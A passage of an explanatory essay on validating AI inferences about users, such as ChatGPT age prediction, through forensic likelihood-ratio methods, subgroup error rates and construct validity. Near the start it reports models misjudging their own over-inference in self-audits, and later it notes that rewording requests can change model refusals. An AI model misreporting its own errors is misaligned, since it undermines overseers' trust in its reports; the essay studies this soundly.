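An obvious safeguard is to have each model check its own claims. Sun and colleagues tried this by asking the models to sort the claims they had just made into the same four categories. Here are the results for six of the 12:

| Model | Over-inference by its own count | Over-inference by the judge's count |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13% | 49% |
| GPT-4o mini | 20% | 45% |
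| Gemini 3 Flash | 41% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42% | 35% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 35% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 58% | 43% |

Qwen3-8B reported the least over-inference of the 12 models but had the highest rate by the judge's count. Across all 12, the self-reported and judged rankings had a correlation of −0.60, so models that reported less over-inference tended to commit more of it. This reversal is uncertain because the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.90 to +0.06, and the correlation weakens to about −0.33 without Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o mini.

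The self-audits would mislead even if the true correlation were zero, because models differ in how strictly they judge their own claims. Suppose two models each make 100 claims, 40 of which go beyond the evidence. The stricter model flags 36 of its 40 unsupported claims and 12 of the other 60, so it reports a rate of 48%. The more lenient model flags 12 of its 40 unsupported claims and one of the other 60, so it reports 13%.

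Both models in this example still flag unsupported claims much more often than supported ones, so a self-audit can help find a model's worst answers. In the study, when one answer had an above-average share of unsupported claims and another from the same model had a below-average share, the self-audit gave the worse answer the higher score 58% to 83% of the time, depending on the model. In forensic terms, the audits discriminate to some extent but aren't calibrated to a common scale.

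Using one judge for every model avoids most of this problem, as long as the judge is equally strict with all of them. One human checked 400 claims without seeing the judge's answers and agreed with the judge in 95% of cases on whether a claim went beyond the evidence. This is good support for the overall rates, although it relies on a single checker. The sample also included only about 33 claims for each of the 12 models, too few to show whether the judge, Claude Opus 4.7, was more lenient with a closely related model, Claude Opus 4.6.

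Invented people are adequate for testing whether a claim follows from three facts, because the judge needs to know only those facts. They can't be used to measure how often a guess would be right about a real user, because a researcher or a language model wrote each "true" profile, and the researchers deliberately made a third of the profiles fit stereotypes and another third defy them.

### Asking the users

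Users can check some inferences about themselves if they see them. For *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) built a tool that generated inferences from people's own ChatGPT histories and linked each one to the messages behind it. Eighteen regular users reviewed 215 inferences. They were more curious than distressed, but most found at least one inference that made them uncomfortable, usually because it misrepresented them or because they didn't expect a system to know or use it. They were much less comfortable with advertisers using the inferences than with the chatbot's provider using them.

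In *Beyond PII*, Wang and Feamster (2026) surveyed 240 Americans and found that they did only a little better than chance at anticipating which personal attributes a model could infer from a piece of text. Warning people to be careful about what they type is therefore unlikely to protect them.

### Probes and the word-count baseline

A model might also infer a user's traits without including them in its output. Researchers look for such inferences with probes. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict something, such as the user's age group, from the model's activations. These are the internal numbers the model computes as it processes a conversation.

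In 2024, Chen and colleagues trained probes on the activations of Llama-2-Chat-13B to predict users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Their most accurate probes were right 94% to 98% of the time. They took this as evidence that the chatbot builds an internal model of its user.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested how well a classifier could do on the same conversations without the language model. The classifier used only counts of words, word pairs and short strings of letters, giving rarer ones more weight. Chen and colleagues used two sets of probes. They applied the "reading" probes after a prompt that asked the model about the user, and the "control" probes at the end of the user's message.

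| Attribute | Choosing the largest group | Word counts | Reading probes | Control probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

The probes did much better than always choosing the largest group, but only about as well as word counts. Every control probe scored slightly below the word counts. The probes could therefore have reached their scores by picking up obvious words preserved in the model's activations.

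Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat play users with assigned attributes, and the models wrote those attributes into the users' messages. This is why word counts from those messages alone scored so well, between 0.91 and 0.98.

Garg also trained the word-count classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama's. Its scores fell to 0.88 for age, 0.76 for gender and 0.90 for socioeconomic status. There were no Llama conversations for education. Garg concludes that some of the clues came from GPT-3.5's writing style, which is plausible for age and socioeconomic status. But a gender classifier trained and tested only on Llama's conversations scored 0.77, so the gender score may have fallen because Llama's conversations contained fewer clues.

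The model may still have an internal view of its user despite the word-count result. Word counts already score 0.98, so a probe has almost no room to show that the model has inferred anything more. A more informative test would use conversations in which the wording doesn't reveal the attribute. Garg's analysis of other probes, which predict whether a statement is true, gives an example of a positive result. Probes trained on comparisons of numbers scored 0.97 on Spanish–English translations, while a classifier that used only the wording scored 0.49, about the same as guessing.

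Even a successful probe would show only that the activations contain the information, not that the model uses it. Chen and colleagues also used their control probes to steer the model's answers by changing its activations. This kind of experiment can provide evidence about whether the model uses the information, and the word-count baseline doesn't address that evidence.

### Age prediction in ChatGPT

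OpenAI began using age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026. Its announcement listed several signals: how long an account has existed, the times of day when it is active, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age. The system therefore uses behaviour as well as any clues in the conversations. In October 2026 OpenAI gave new details of how it works. The system is meant to help the chatbot judge whether an account may belong to someone under 18, according to *كيف يعرف "شات جي بي تي" عمر المستخدم* (2026), an article in the Emirati newspaper الإمارات اليوم. A parent and child who share an account could produce a mixture of signals that fits neither of them.

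If the system predicts that a user is under 18, ChatGPT applies extra restrictions, for example on violent or sexual role play. OpenAI also chose to apply them when it isn't confident of someone's age. This sets the threshold so that the system misses fewer teenagers but restricts more adults. The system isn't abstaining in uncertain cases, because the user still receives a decision.

The January announcement didn't report how often the system treats adults as minors or misses teenagers. The donated-history study can't provide these rates because it had no participants under 18 and Llama 3.3 received only the participants' messages. Its results are still a reason to check whether an age predictor makes more mistakes with some groups of adults than with others.

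Identifying teenagers correctly helps only if the protections work. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, tested ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI introduced in August 2026. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, describes a tester who posed as a 13-year-old on an account linked to a parent and talked for 15 minutes about harming herself without triggering an alert. Age prediction probably wasn't at fault, since the tester had presented herself as a child.

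Adults whom the system wrongly treats as minors can restore full access by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-verification company. This is useful for people willing to do it, but it requires them to share more personal data to correct the system's error.

Appeals are a poor measure of the system's errors because many mistakes would never be discovered, as in the FBI's voiceprint survey. An adult mistaken for a minor won't appeal if they don't notice the restrictions or don't want to send a selfie, and a teenager mistaken for an adult has little reason to report it.

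## Applying forensic validation to AI inferences about users

Imagine a chatbot company that wants to keep children away from violent and sexual role play. It builds a classifier that reads what someone has typed over the past 30 days and flags the account if the writer seems to be under 18. Age is a convenient trait to begin with, since everyone has a true age and most people have a document that proves it. The company could validate its flag much as a forensic laboratory validates a voice-comparison system:

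1. State the two propositions: the person who typed the messages is under 18, or that person is 18 or over. If a parent and child share an account, neither proposition fits, so the company should count shared accounts separately.
2. Define the relevant population. The flag has to separate the service's own teenagers from its own adults, who include students, teachers and parents helping with homework. Adults recruited elsewhere may be much easier to tell from teenagers.
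3. Establish the true ages of a random sample of users, flagged or not, by checking documents. The age people typed when they signed up won't do, because a 15-year-old who wants an unrestricted account has a reason to lie. The company should also report how many people refused to take part.
4. Match the conditions of use, such as language, number of messages and time of year. A classifier that relies on questions about homework might work well in May and badly in August.
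5. Keep test users, including all their messages, out of training.
6. Calibrate the scores on another group of users with known ages, which turns the scores into likelihood ratios.
7. Report error rates for each group of users that the classifier might treat differently.
8. Allow the classifier to answer "no opinion", and count how often it does.
9. Write down, before anyone sees the test results, which results would stop the company from using the flag.

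Most of this follows the 2021 consensus statement by Morrison and colleagues, but the separate results for each group and the option of a "no opinion" answer are additions.

The third step is the most expensive. If 5% of users are under 18, a random sample needs about 20,000 people to include 1,000 minors. Suppose the classifier flags 900 of the 1,000 minors and 950 of the 19,000 adults. Its detection rate is then 90% (95% confidence interval about 88% to 92%), and its false alarm rate is 5% (about 4.7% to 5.3%). The sample also provides the base rate of minors, which sign-up ages would probably understate. But to get these figures, the company has to inspect thousands of identity documents, including some children's, and it needs a separate justification for that.

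### How many flags are right

Now suppose the company applies the flag to 1,000,000 users, 5% of whom are minors:

| | Minors | Adults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45,000 | 47,500 | 92,500 |
| Not flagged | 5,000 | 902,500 | 907,500 |
| Total | 50,000 | 950,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 45,000 of the 92,500 flags (48.6%) are correct. As with the hypothetical voice test for depression, most flags are wrong because the trait is uncommon.

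The likelihood ratio gives the same answer. A flag is 0.90/0.05 = 18 times as probable for a minor as for an adult. The prior odds are 50,000 to 950,000, or 1 to 19. Multiplying them by 18 gives posterior odds of 18 to 19, so the probability that a flagged user is a minor is 18/37, or 48.6%.

If the company sells the same classifier to a homework service where 20% of users are minors, the prior odds are 1 to 4 and the posterior odds are 18 to 4, a probability of 81.8%. The classifier is no better than before, so the company can't advertise "82% of flags are correct" as a property of its product.

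The equation can also be used to calculate the likelihood ratio needed for a given share of flags to be right. For 90% of flags to be right on the original service, the posterior odds have to be 9 to 1, so the likelihood ratio has to be 9 × 19 = 171. With detection still at 90%, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.5%.

The ratio of 18 is also an average over everyone the classifier flags. One account might barely cross the threshold with a ratio of 3, giving a probability of about 14% that the user is a minor. Another might have a ratio of 200 and a probability of 91%. Calibrated ratios would let a company treat these two users differently, which it can't do if it keeps only the yes-or-no flag.

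### Calibrating likelihood ratios for text

Forensic linguists already calculate likelihood ratios from text, although usually to assess whether two documents have the same author rather than to estimate an author's age. Their results are the best available guide to what can go wrong in steps 4 to 6.

*Validation in Forensic Text Comparison* (2024) tested how validation results change when the test data don't match the case. It used Amazon reviews of about 700 to 800 words and counted the 140 most common words and punctuation marks in each. In the imagined case, the disputed text was about beauty products and the suspect's known text was about films and television. For pairs on those topics, the system's Cllr, the score on which 1 means no useful information, was 0.78. It was 0.66 for pairs about groceries and phones, and 0.53 for pairs about home products and electronics, two topics with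 a lot in common. Pairs chosen without regard to topic gave 0.64. An expert who validated the system on this mixture would therefore have overstated how well it worked for the case.

A second experiment kept the beauty-and-film test pairs but took the background and calibration data from other topics. The system separated authors about as well as before, with the discrimination part of Cllr staying near 0.74. The calibration part rose from 0.04 to 0.24 with the general mixture and to 0.55 with the home and electronics reviews. With those reviews, the average Cllr was about 1.29, so a court would have done better to ignore the system. An accuracy score based on ranking would not have revealed the problem. A company that calibrates its age flag on all its users and then applies it inside a coding assistant could make the same mistake.

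Long texts cause a different problem. LambdaG, the method in *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (2024), hides most content words. For each remaining word, it divides the word's probability under the suspect's grammar by its probability under other people's, then adds up the logarithms of these ratios over the whole document. Barlow, Nini and Manino (2026) report in *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* that many of the raw scores lie between 50 and 100, which is absurdly large given that a score of 4 already means a ratio of 10,000. They suspect that the method counts each repetition of a writer's habits as new evidence.

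An age classifier could easily overstate its evidence by counting repeated clues as independent. If mentioning a form tutor is three times as common among minors as among adults, and the classifier treats ten mentions as ten independent clues, it multiplies the odds that the user is a minor by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. Ten mentions by one person are much weaker evidence than that, because a teacher would also mention form tutors repeatedly.

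Barlow and colleagues tested a correction that multiplies the score by the share of words that occur only once in the document. A raw score of 40 for a text of 1,000 words, 100 of which occur once, becomes 4. Across 15 collections of English texts, this correction did at least as well as ordinary calibration in about 45% of tests. It needs no calibration data, which is useful because ordinary calibration sometimes produced a Cllr above 1 when it had only 40 or 60 pairs to learn from. But nobody has yet proved why the correction works, and Barlow and colleagues still want experts to validate it for each case.

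A system that is well calibrated on average can still give an absurd result in an individual case. In *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese*, Ghatpande, Tsuge and colleagues (2026) divided 2,287 bloggers into five batches so that no test author appeared in the training or calibration data. Their best combination of systems had a Cllr of 0.325 and was well calibrated overall, but it gave one same-author pair a likelihood ratio of about 10²⁸, which they call implausibly large. All the texts were blog posts, and the team has not yet tested mismatched material, such as an email against a social media post.

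The company could prevent such results by capping its ratios at what the test can support. Suppose half the minors in its sample score above some level and none of the 19,000 adults do. The true rate for adults could still be as high as about 3 in 19,000, so the evidence supports a ratio of about 3,000 for scores above that level, and anything higher comes from the model's assumptions.

### Subgroups, "no opinion" and a rule for stopping

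An overall false alarm rate of 5% can hide a much higher rate for one group. Suppose a tenth of the adults write in a second language and the classifier flags 20% of them, perhaps because it treats simple sentences as a sign of youth. That is 19,000 of 95,000 people. The other 855,000 adults account for 28,500 false alarms, a rate of 3.3%. The overall rate is still 5%, but adults writing in a second language are six times as likely as other adults to lose access. The average gender score in the study of donated ChatGPT histories hid a similar problem.

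To measure a false alarm rate of 5% to within two percentage points, the company needs about 450 adults in each group. It should also report results separately for users aged 16 to 17 and 18 to 20, because a classifier could do well overall by separating 13-year-olds from 40-year-olds while doing no better than chance near the legal boundary.

"No opinion" helps only if it changes what happens to the user. Suppose the company raises its threshold and adds a middle category:

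| | Minors | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 35,000 | 9,500 |
| No opinion | 12,000 | 85,500 |
| Cleared | 3,000 | 855,000 |

Now 79% of flags are correct. But if the company restricts the "no opinion" accounts as well, it restricts 95,000 adults, twice as many as before. If it doesn't restrict them, it misses 15,000 minors instead of 5,000. It could instead wait for more messages or apply a milder measure, such as hiding only the most extreme material. Whichever it chooses, the validation report should cover all three categories.

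The company's stopping rule might be not to use the flag if the ratios overstate the evidence, or if the false alarm rate in any group could plausibly exceed 8%. The 8% limit is a judgment call. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, argue that no universal accuracy threshold establishes validity, and that the evidence required depends on how serious the errors are, who suffers them, whether anyone can reverse them and what the alternatives are. Writing the limit down in advance at least stops the company from choosing it to suit the result.

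They also set out how to respond to different findings. If a claim has no defensible meaning, the institution should reformulate or withdraw it. If the claim is meaningful but the evidence is too weak, the institution should gather more evidence, narrow the use or withhold the claim. If the evidence supports a limited use, regulators should permit only that use. If new evidence contradicts the claim, the institution should suspend it and reconsider decisions already based on it. For example, a company that discovers in June that its flag fails for second-language writers should stop using the flag and restore the accounts it restricted in March.

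The test should cover the whole process that leads from a user's messages to a restriction. Grant (2022) proposes in *The Idea of Progress in Forensic Authorship Analysis* that forensic linguists validate the protocols used to answer case questions, rather than validating systems in general. For the age flag, the protocol includes any human review and the appeal process, either of which could correct errors or add new ones.

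### Where the comparison with forensics breaks down

Morrison and colleagues wrote their recommendations for evidence in court and did not cover investigative uses. A court combines an expert's likelihood ratio with other evidence about one suspect. A chatbot company that infers its users' traits calculates the ratio, sets the prior odds and makes the decision itself, for a million people at once and often with no other evidence about them.

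The classifier may also repeat the decision every month. If each month's errors were independent, an adult with a 5% chance of a false alarm each month would have a 46% chance of at least one in a year (1 − 0.95¹²). But the classifier will tend to make the same mistake about the same person, so the figure lies between 5% and 46%, and a one-off test can't show where.

Scale is also an advantage, because a large company can recruit thousands of users and run randomised trials, whereas a forensic laboratory may struggle to find 100 suitable speakers. The company could, for example, randomly assign flagged accounts to two kinds of protection and compare the results. This would help show whether acting on the predictions improves anything, which, as Mukundan and colleagues point out, a good predictor doesn't guarantee.

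A defendant can hire an expert to dispute the other side's choice of data, but users rarely know that a score exists. An independent assessor with access to the test data could do part of the expert's job. Users also need a way to challenge the result, and Mukundan and colleagues argue that this shouldn't require them to disprove a hidden trait. An adult willing to show a document can prove her age, but she can't prove that she isn't impulsive.

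Writers can also change how they write. Barlow and colleagues describe the case of Jamie Starbuck, who impersonated his wife Debbie in writing. He had noticed that she used a lot of semicolons, and he used even more. LambdaG would have been vulnerable to this, because every extra semicolon could add to the score. Teenagers who want an unrestricted chatbot have a reason to find out which habits reveal their age, and thousands of them can share what they learn. A test on messages from before the launch would not show any resulting drop in detection. If detection falls from 90% to 60% while false alarms stay at 5%, the likelihood ratio falls to 12, only 39% of flags are right and the company misses 20,000 minors.

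A forensic laboratory can validate the same version of a program that it uses in a case, but a company may replace its language model several times a year. Mukundan and colleagues want institutions to specify in advance which changes, such as a new model, population or workflow, require a new validation. Reusing the same test users each time is cheaper, but developers will gradually tune the system to them, so the company needs to keep recruiting new ones.

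### When the trait has no settled definition

The company might decide that age is a crude guide to who needs protection and try to flag "emotionally vulnerable" users instead. No document records vulnerability, so the company has nothing to check its flags against in step 3 until someone defines the term.

Psychologists call the underlying issue construct validity, or whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) traces it to Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who argued in 1955 that it matters whenever people interpret a test as measuring a quality they can't measure directly. It also describes a framework by Hanna Wallach and colleagues that separates the broad idea, a precise definition of it, the instrument and the resulting scores. Developers often skip the definition. They ask a model to rate "vulnerability" from 1 to 10 and get a number for everyone, without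 having decided whether a recently bereaved but well-supported person should score high.

*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) lists several kinds of evidence that could support such a score. Applied to vulnerability, they give these questions:

- Does the score cover the whole concept, or only the part that is easy to find in text, such as sad language?
- Does it predict something outside the test, such as whether a person later seeks help?
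- Does it agree with other measures of vulnerability?
- Does it stay independent of things that aren't vulnerability, such as poor spelling?

Agreement between the model and human raters is weak evidence if both make the same mistake, such as taking short, blunt messages as a sign of distress.

More data may not help validate an inference. Mukundan and colleagues give the example of an employer that predicts how long applicants will stay in a job and treats a low prediction as a sign of poor diligence. But people also leave because of bad managers or better offers. If both explanations fit the employment records equally well, more records of the same kind won't show which is correct. Similarly, a user who sends messages at 3 a.m. may be distressed, but may also be working a night shift or caring for a new baby.

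Some inferences about health or personality may still be valid. Software that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina is a good example, because the disease has a clinical definition and leaves visible signs in the retina. Even so, Mukundan and colleagues treat the evidence as support for detecting the disease, and want further validation before the software guides treatment in a particular clinic. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) makes the general point that validity is a property of how a score is interpreted and used, not of the test itself. For example, a vulnerability score might be good enough for deciding when to show a helpline number but far too weak for deciding whom to refuse a loan.

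The company may do better with a narrower target than "vulnerable", such as "the user wrote about wanting to hurt themselves this week". Trained readers can check that in the messages with much less room for dispute. The narrower flag will miss people who hide their distress, but the company will know what it means. Age has a milder version of the same problem. A birth certificate can show whether someone is 17, but not whether they need more protection than a particular 19-year-old.

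### Should companies validate every use?

The numbers above are the reason to validate each use separately. On one service 48.6% of the classifier's flags are correct, and on another 81.8% are. The same authorship system is useful or worse than useless depending on which reviews were used to calibrate it. A buyer can't tell from a vendor's general accuracy figure which of these situations applies.

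Mukundan and colleagues also argue on moral grounds that people whose opportunities depend on a claim about them are entitled to ask what supports it, and that the institution making the claim should have to answer. They propose a "Validity Case", a document that states the claim, the evidence, the permitted uses and the person responsible for handling challenges. A benefit that depends on the inference being right should count in the system's favour only as far as the evidence supports the inference. The age flag can't be credited with protecting 50,000 children if it finds only 45,000, or if the restrictions don't protect them.

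Many organisations lack the resources to validate inferences separately for each setting. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) agrees that evaluators should define what they are measuring in each setting, but notes that many organisations adopting AI have no evaluation staff and rely on ready-made tests that rarely address their questions. The number of users can also limit testing. A homework service with 3,000 users, 20% of them minors, has only 600 minors to test, even if they all agree to take part. Separate tests also make products hard to compare, which is why van Lierop and colleagues want forensic researchers to use public benchmark datasets.

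Vendors and the services that use their classifiers could share some of the validation work. A vendor could validate its classifier for several typical populations, and a small service could check which of them its users resemble. Mukundan and colleagues accept such shared evidence as long as someone justifies applying it locally. Public benchmarks could serve as a first screen, since a system that fails on easy data is unlikely to succeed on harder data.

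This wouldn't help a service whose users don't resemble the people in any existing test data. In forensic casework, an expert who lacks suitable test data is supposed to stop, and it's hard to see why a company should have more freedom if its decisions seriously affect people. A better objection to the paperwork is that a company can fill in a template without learning anything. Mukundan and colleagues concede that researchers still have to test whether Validity Cases improve decisions.

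### Lighter tests for cheap errors

Most inferences a chatbot makes are trivial. For example, it infers that someone is new to cooking and explains what "fold in the egg whites" means. If the inference is wrong, the user says so and loses a few seconds. Validating it against users' verified cooking experience would take far more effort than the errors justify, and the company would have to collect personal data it doesn't otherwise need. Resources for validation are limited, so validating inferences about cooking leaves less for inferences about fraud or self-harm.

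Users seem fairly comfortable with many inferences. The ChatGPT users in Monteiro and colleagues' study rated their comfort at 4 out of 5 on average. One objected that the tool had inferred a habit from a single request, and wanted to be able to reply that it was wrong. For errors like that, giving users a correction button may be more useful than calculating a Cllr.

Critics can reply that small harms add up. If each of the 47,500 wrongly flagged adults spends five minutes restoring an account, they lose almost 4,000 hours in total. If the errors fall mostly on second-language writers, the same people bear the burden each time. Users also can't correct an error they don't notice, such as a wrong guess that silently changes which answers they get.

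Another risk is that a company makes an inference for a harmless purpose and then uses it for something else. Participants in the ChatGPT study were least comfortable with outside services acting on an inference, at 2.34 out of 5, compared with 2.58 for advertisers and 3.75 for the chatbot's provider. An untested guess about someone's income does little harm in a conversation about holidays, but it could do serious harm if it reached a lender.

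Defenders of lighter testing can accept these points and limit their claim to inferences that users can see and reverse, that expire quickly and that aren't shared outside the service. That seems right, provided the company occasionally audits a random sample to check that the errors do little harm. But the age flag shows why a whole system can't qualify for lighter testing just because one kind of error does little harm. An adult who loses access to violent role play for a day suffers a minor inconvenience, unless getting it back requires a selfie, but failing to flag a 13-year-old may be much more serious.

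### Inferences to forbid however accurate

Some critics think certain inferences should be banned rather than better validated. In *Physiognomic Artificial Intelligence*, Stark and Hutson (2022) compare some modern software to physiognomy, the old practice of reading character from appearance. They argue that lawmakers should prohibit such software and treat it as unfair and deceptive in itself. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) calls for a blanket ban on systems that infer inner behaviour from outward appearance or characteristics, with lighter rules for less ambiguous tasks such as checking that two photographs show the same face.

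The science behind these systems is poor, which is a good reason to reject them now, but a developer could answer that objection with a better study. The more durable objection is that some inferences become more harmful as they become more accurate.

Suppose a government that punishes homosexuality obtains a classifier's output for 1,000,000 chatbot users, 50,000 of whom are gay. With 90% detection and 5% false alarms, the classifier exposes 45,000 gay people and wrongly names 47,500 others. An improved version with 99% detection and 0.5% false alarms exposes 49,500 and wrongly names 4,750. The improved version would pass every step of the validation procedure more easily, but it would also expose 4,500 more gay people and give the police much better reason to trust the list.

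Validating a system that infers sexual orientation is itself dangerous, because the company would first have to compile a test set of thousands of users whose orientation it had confirmed. A ban is meant to prevent exactly this kind of list. An appeal process wouldn't help either, because it is meant to correct wrong inferences, and the correct ones do the most damage.

People object to accurate inferences in milder cases too. Participants in the ChatGPT study rated 166 inferences as accurate but judged 23 of them (14%) not useful for the system to know. One participant said an inference from legal records about gender identity felt like a violation.

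Critics of prohibition worry that it would cover too much. The Tony Blair Institute's *Inferential Biometrics* gives the example of software that estimates customers' ages from their faces when they buy age-restricted products. A ban on inferring personal characteristics from appearance would cover that software, and a carelessly worded ban might also cover the retinal photographs. Supporters can answer by listing forbidden traits and purposes instead of banning a whole technique. The EU's AI Act does this for some biometric inferences, but those bans don't cover inferences from text.

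Enforcement is harder for general-purpose models, which can guess a trait whenever someone asks. *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) cites research showing that a model's refusals can change when someone rewords or repeats a request, so training models to refuse won't be enough. A law can instead forbid employers, insurers and public authorities from seeking or using the inference, whichever model they use. Some will break it secretly, as happens with other discrimination laws, but they will find it harder to make the inference part of an official procedure.

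A ban could also hinder checks for discrimination, because an auditor testing whether the age flag treats gay adults unfairly has to know which adults are gay. Volunteers can tell the auditor their orientation for that purpose only, so software doesn't have to guess everyone else's.

Mukundan and colleagues would keep legal limits separate from validation, so that strong evidence of accuracy could never override those limits. For example, the law could allow the chatbot company to estimate whether a user is under 18 to protect children, but ban it from selling that estimate to advertisers. The law would also need to ban the company from running the same 30 days of messages through a classifier for religion or sexual orientation, even if that classifier had a lower error rate than the one for age.
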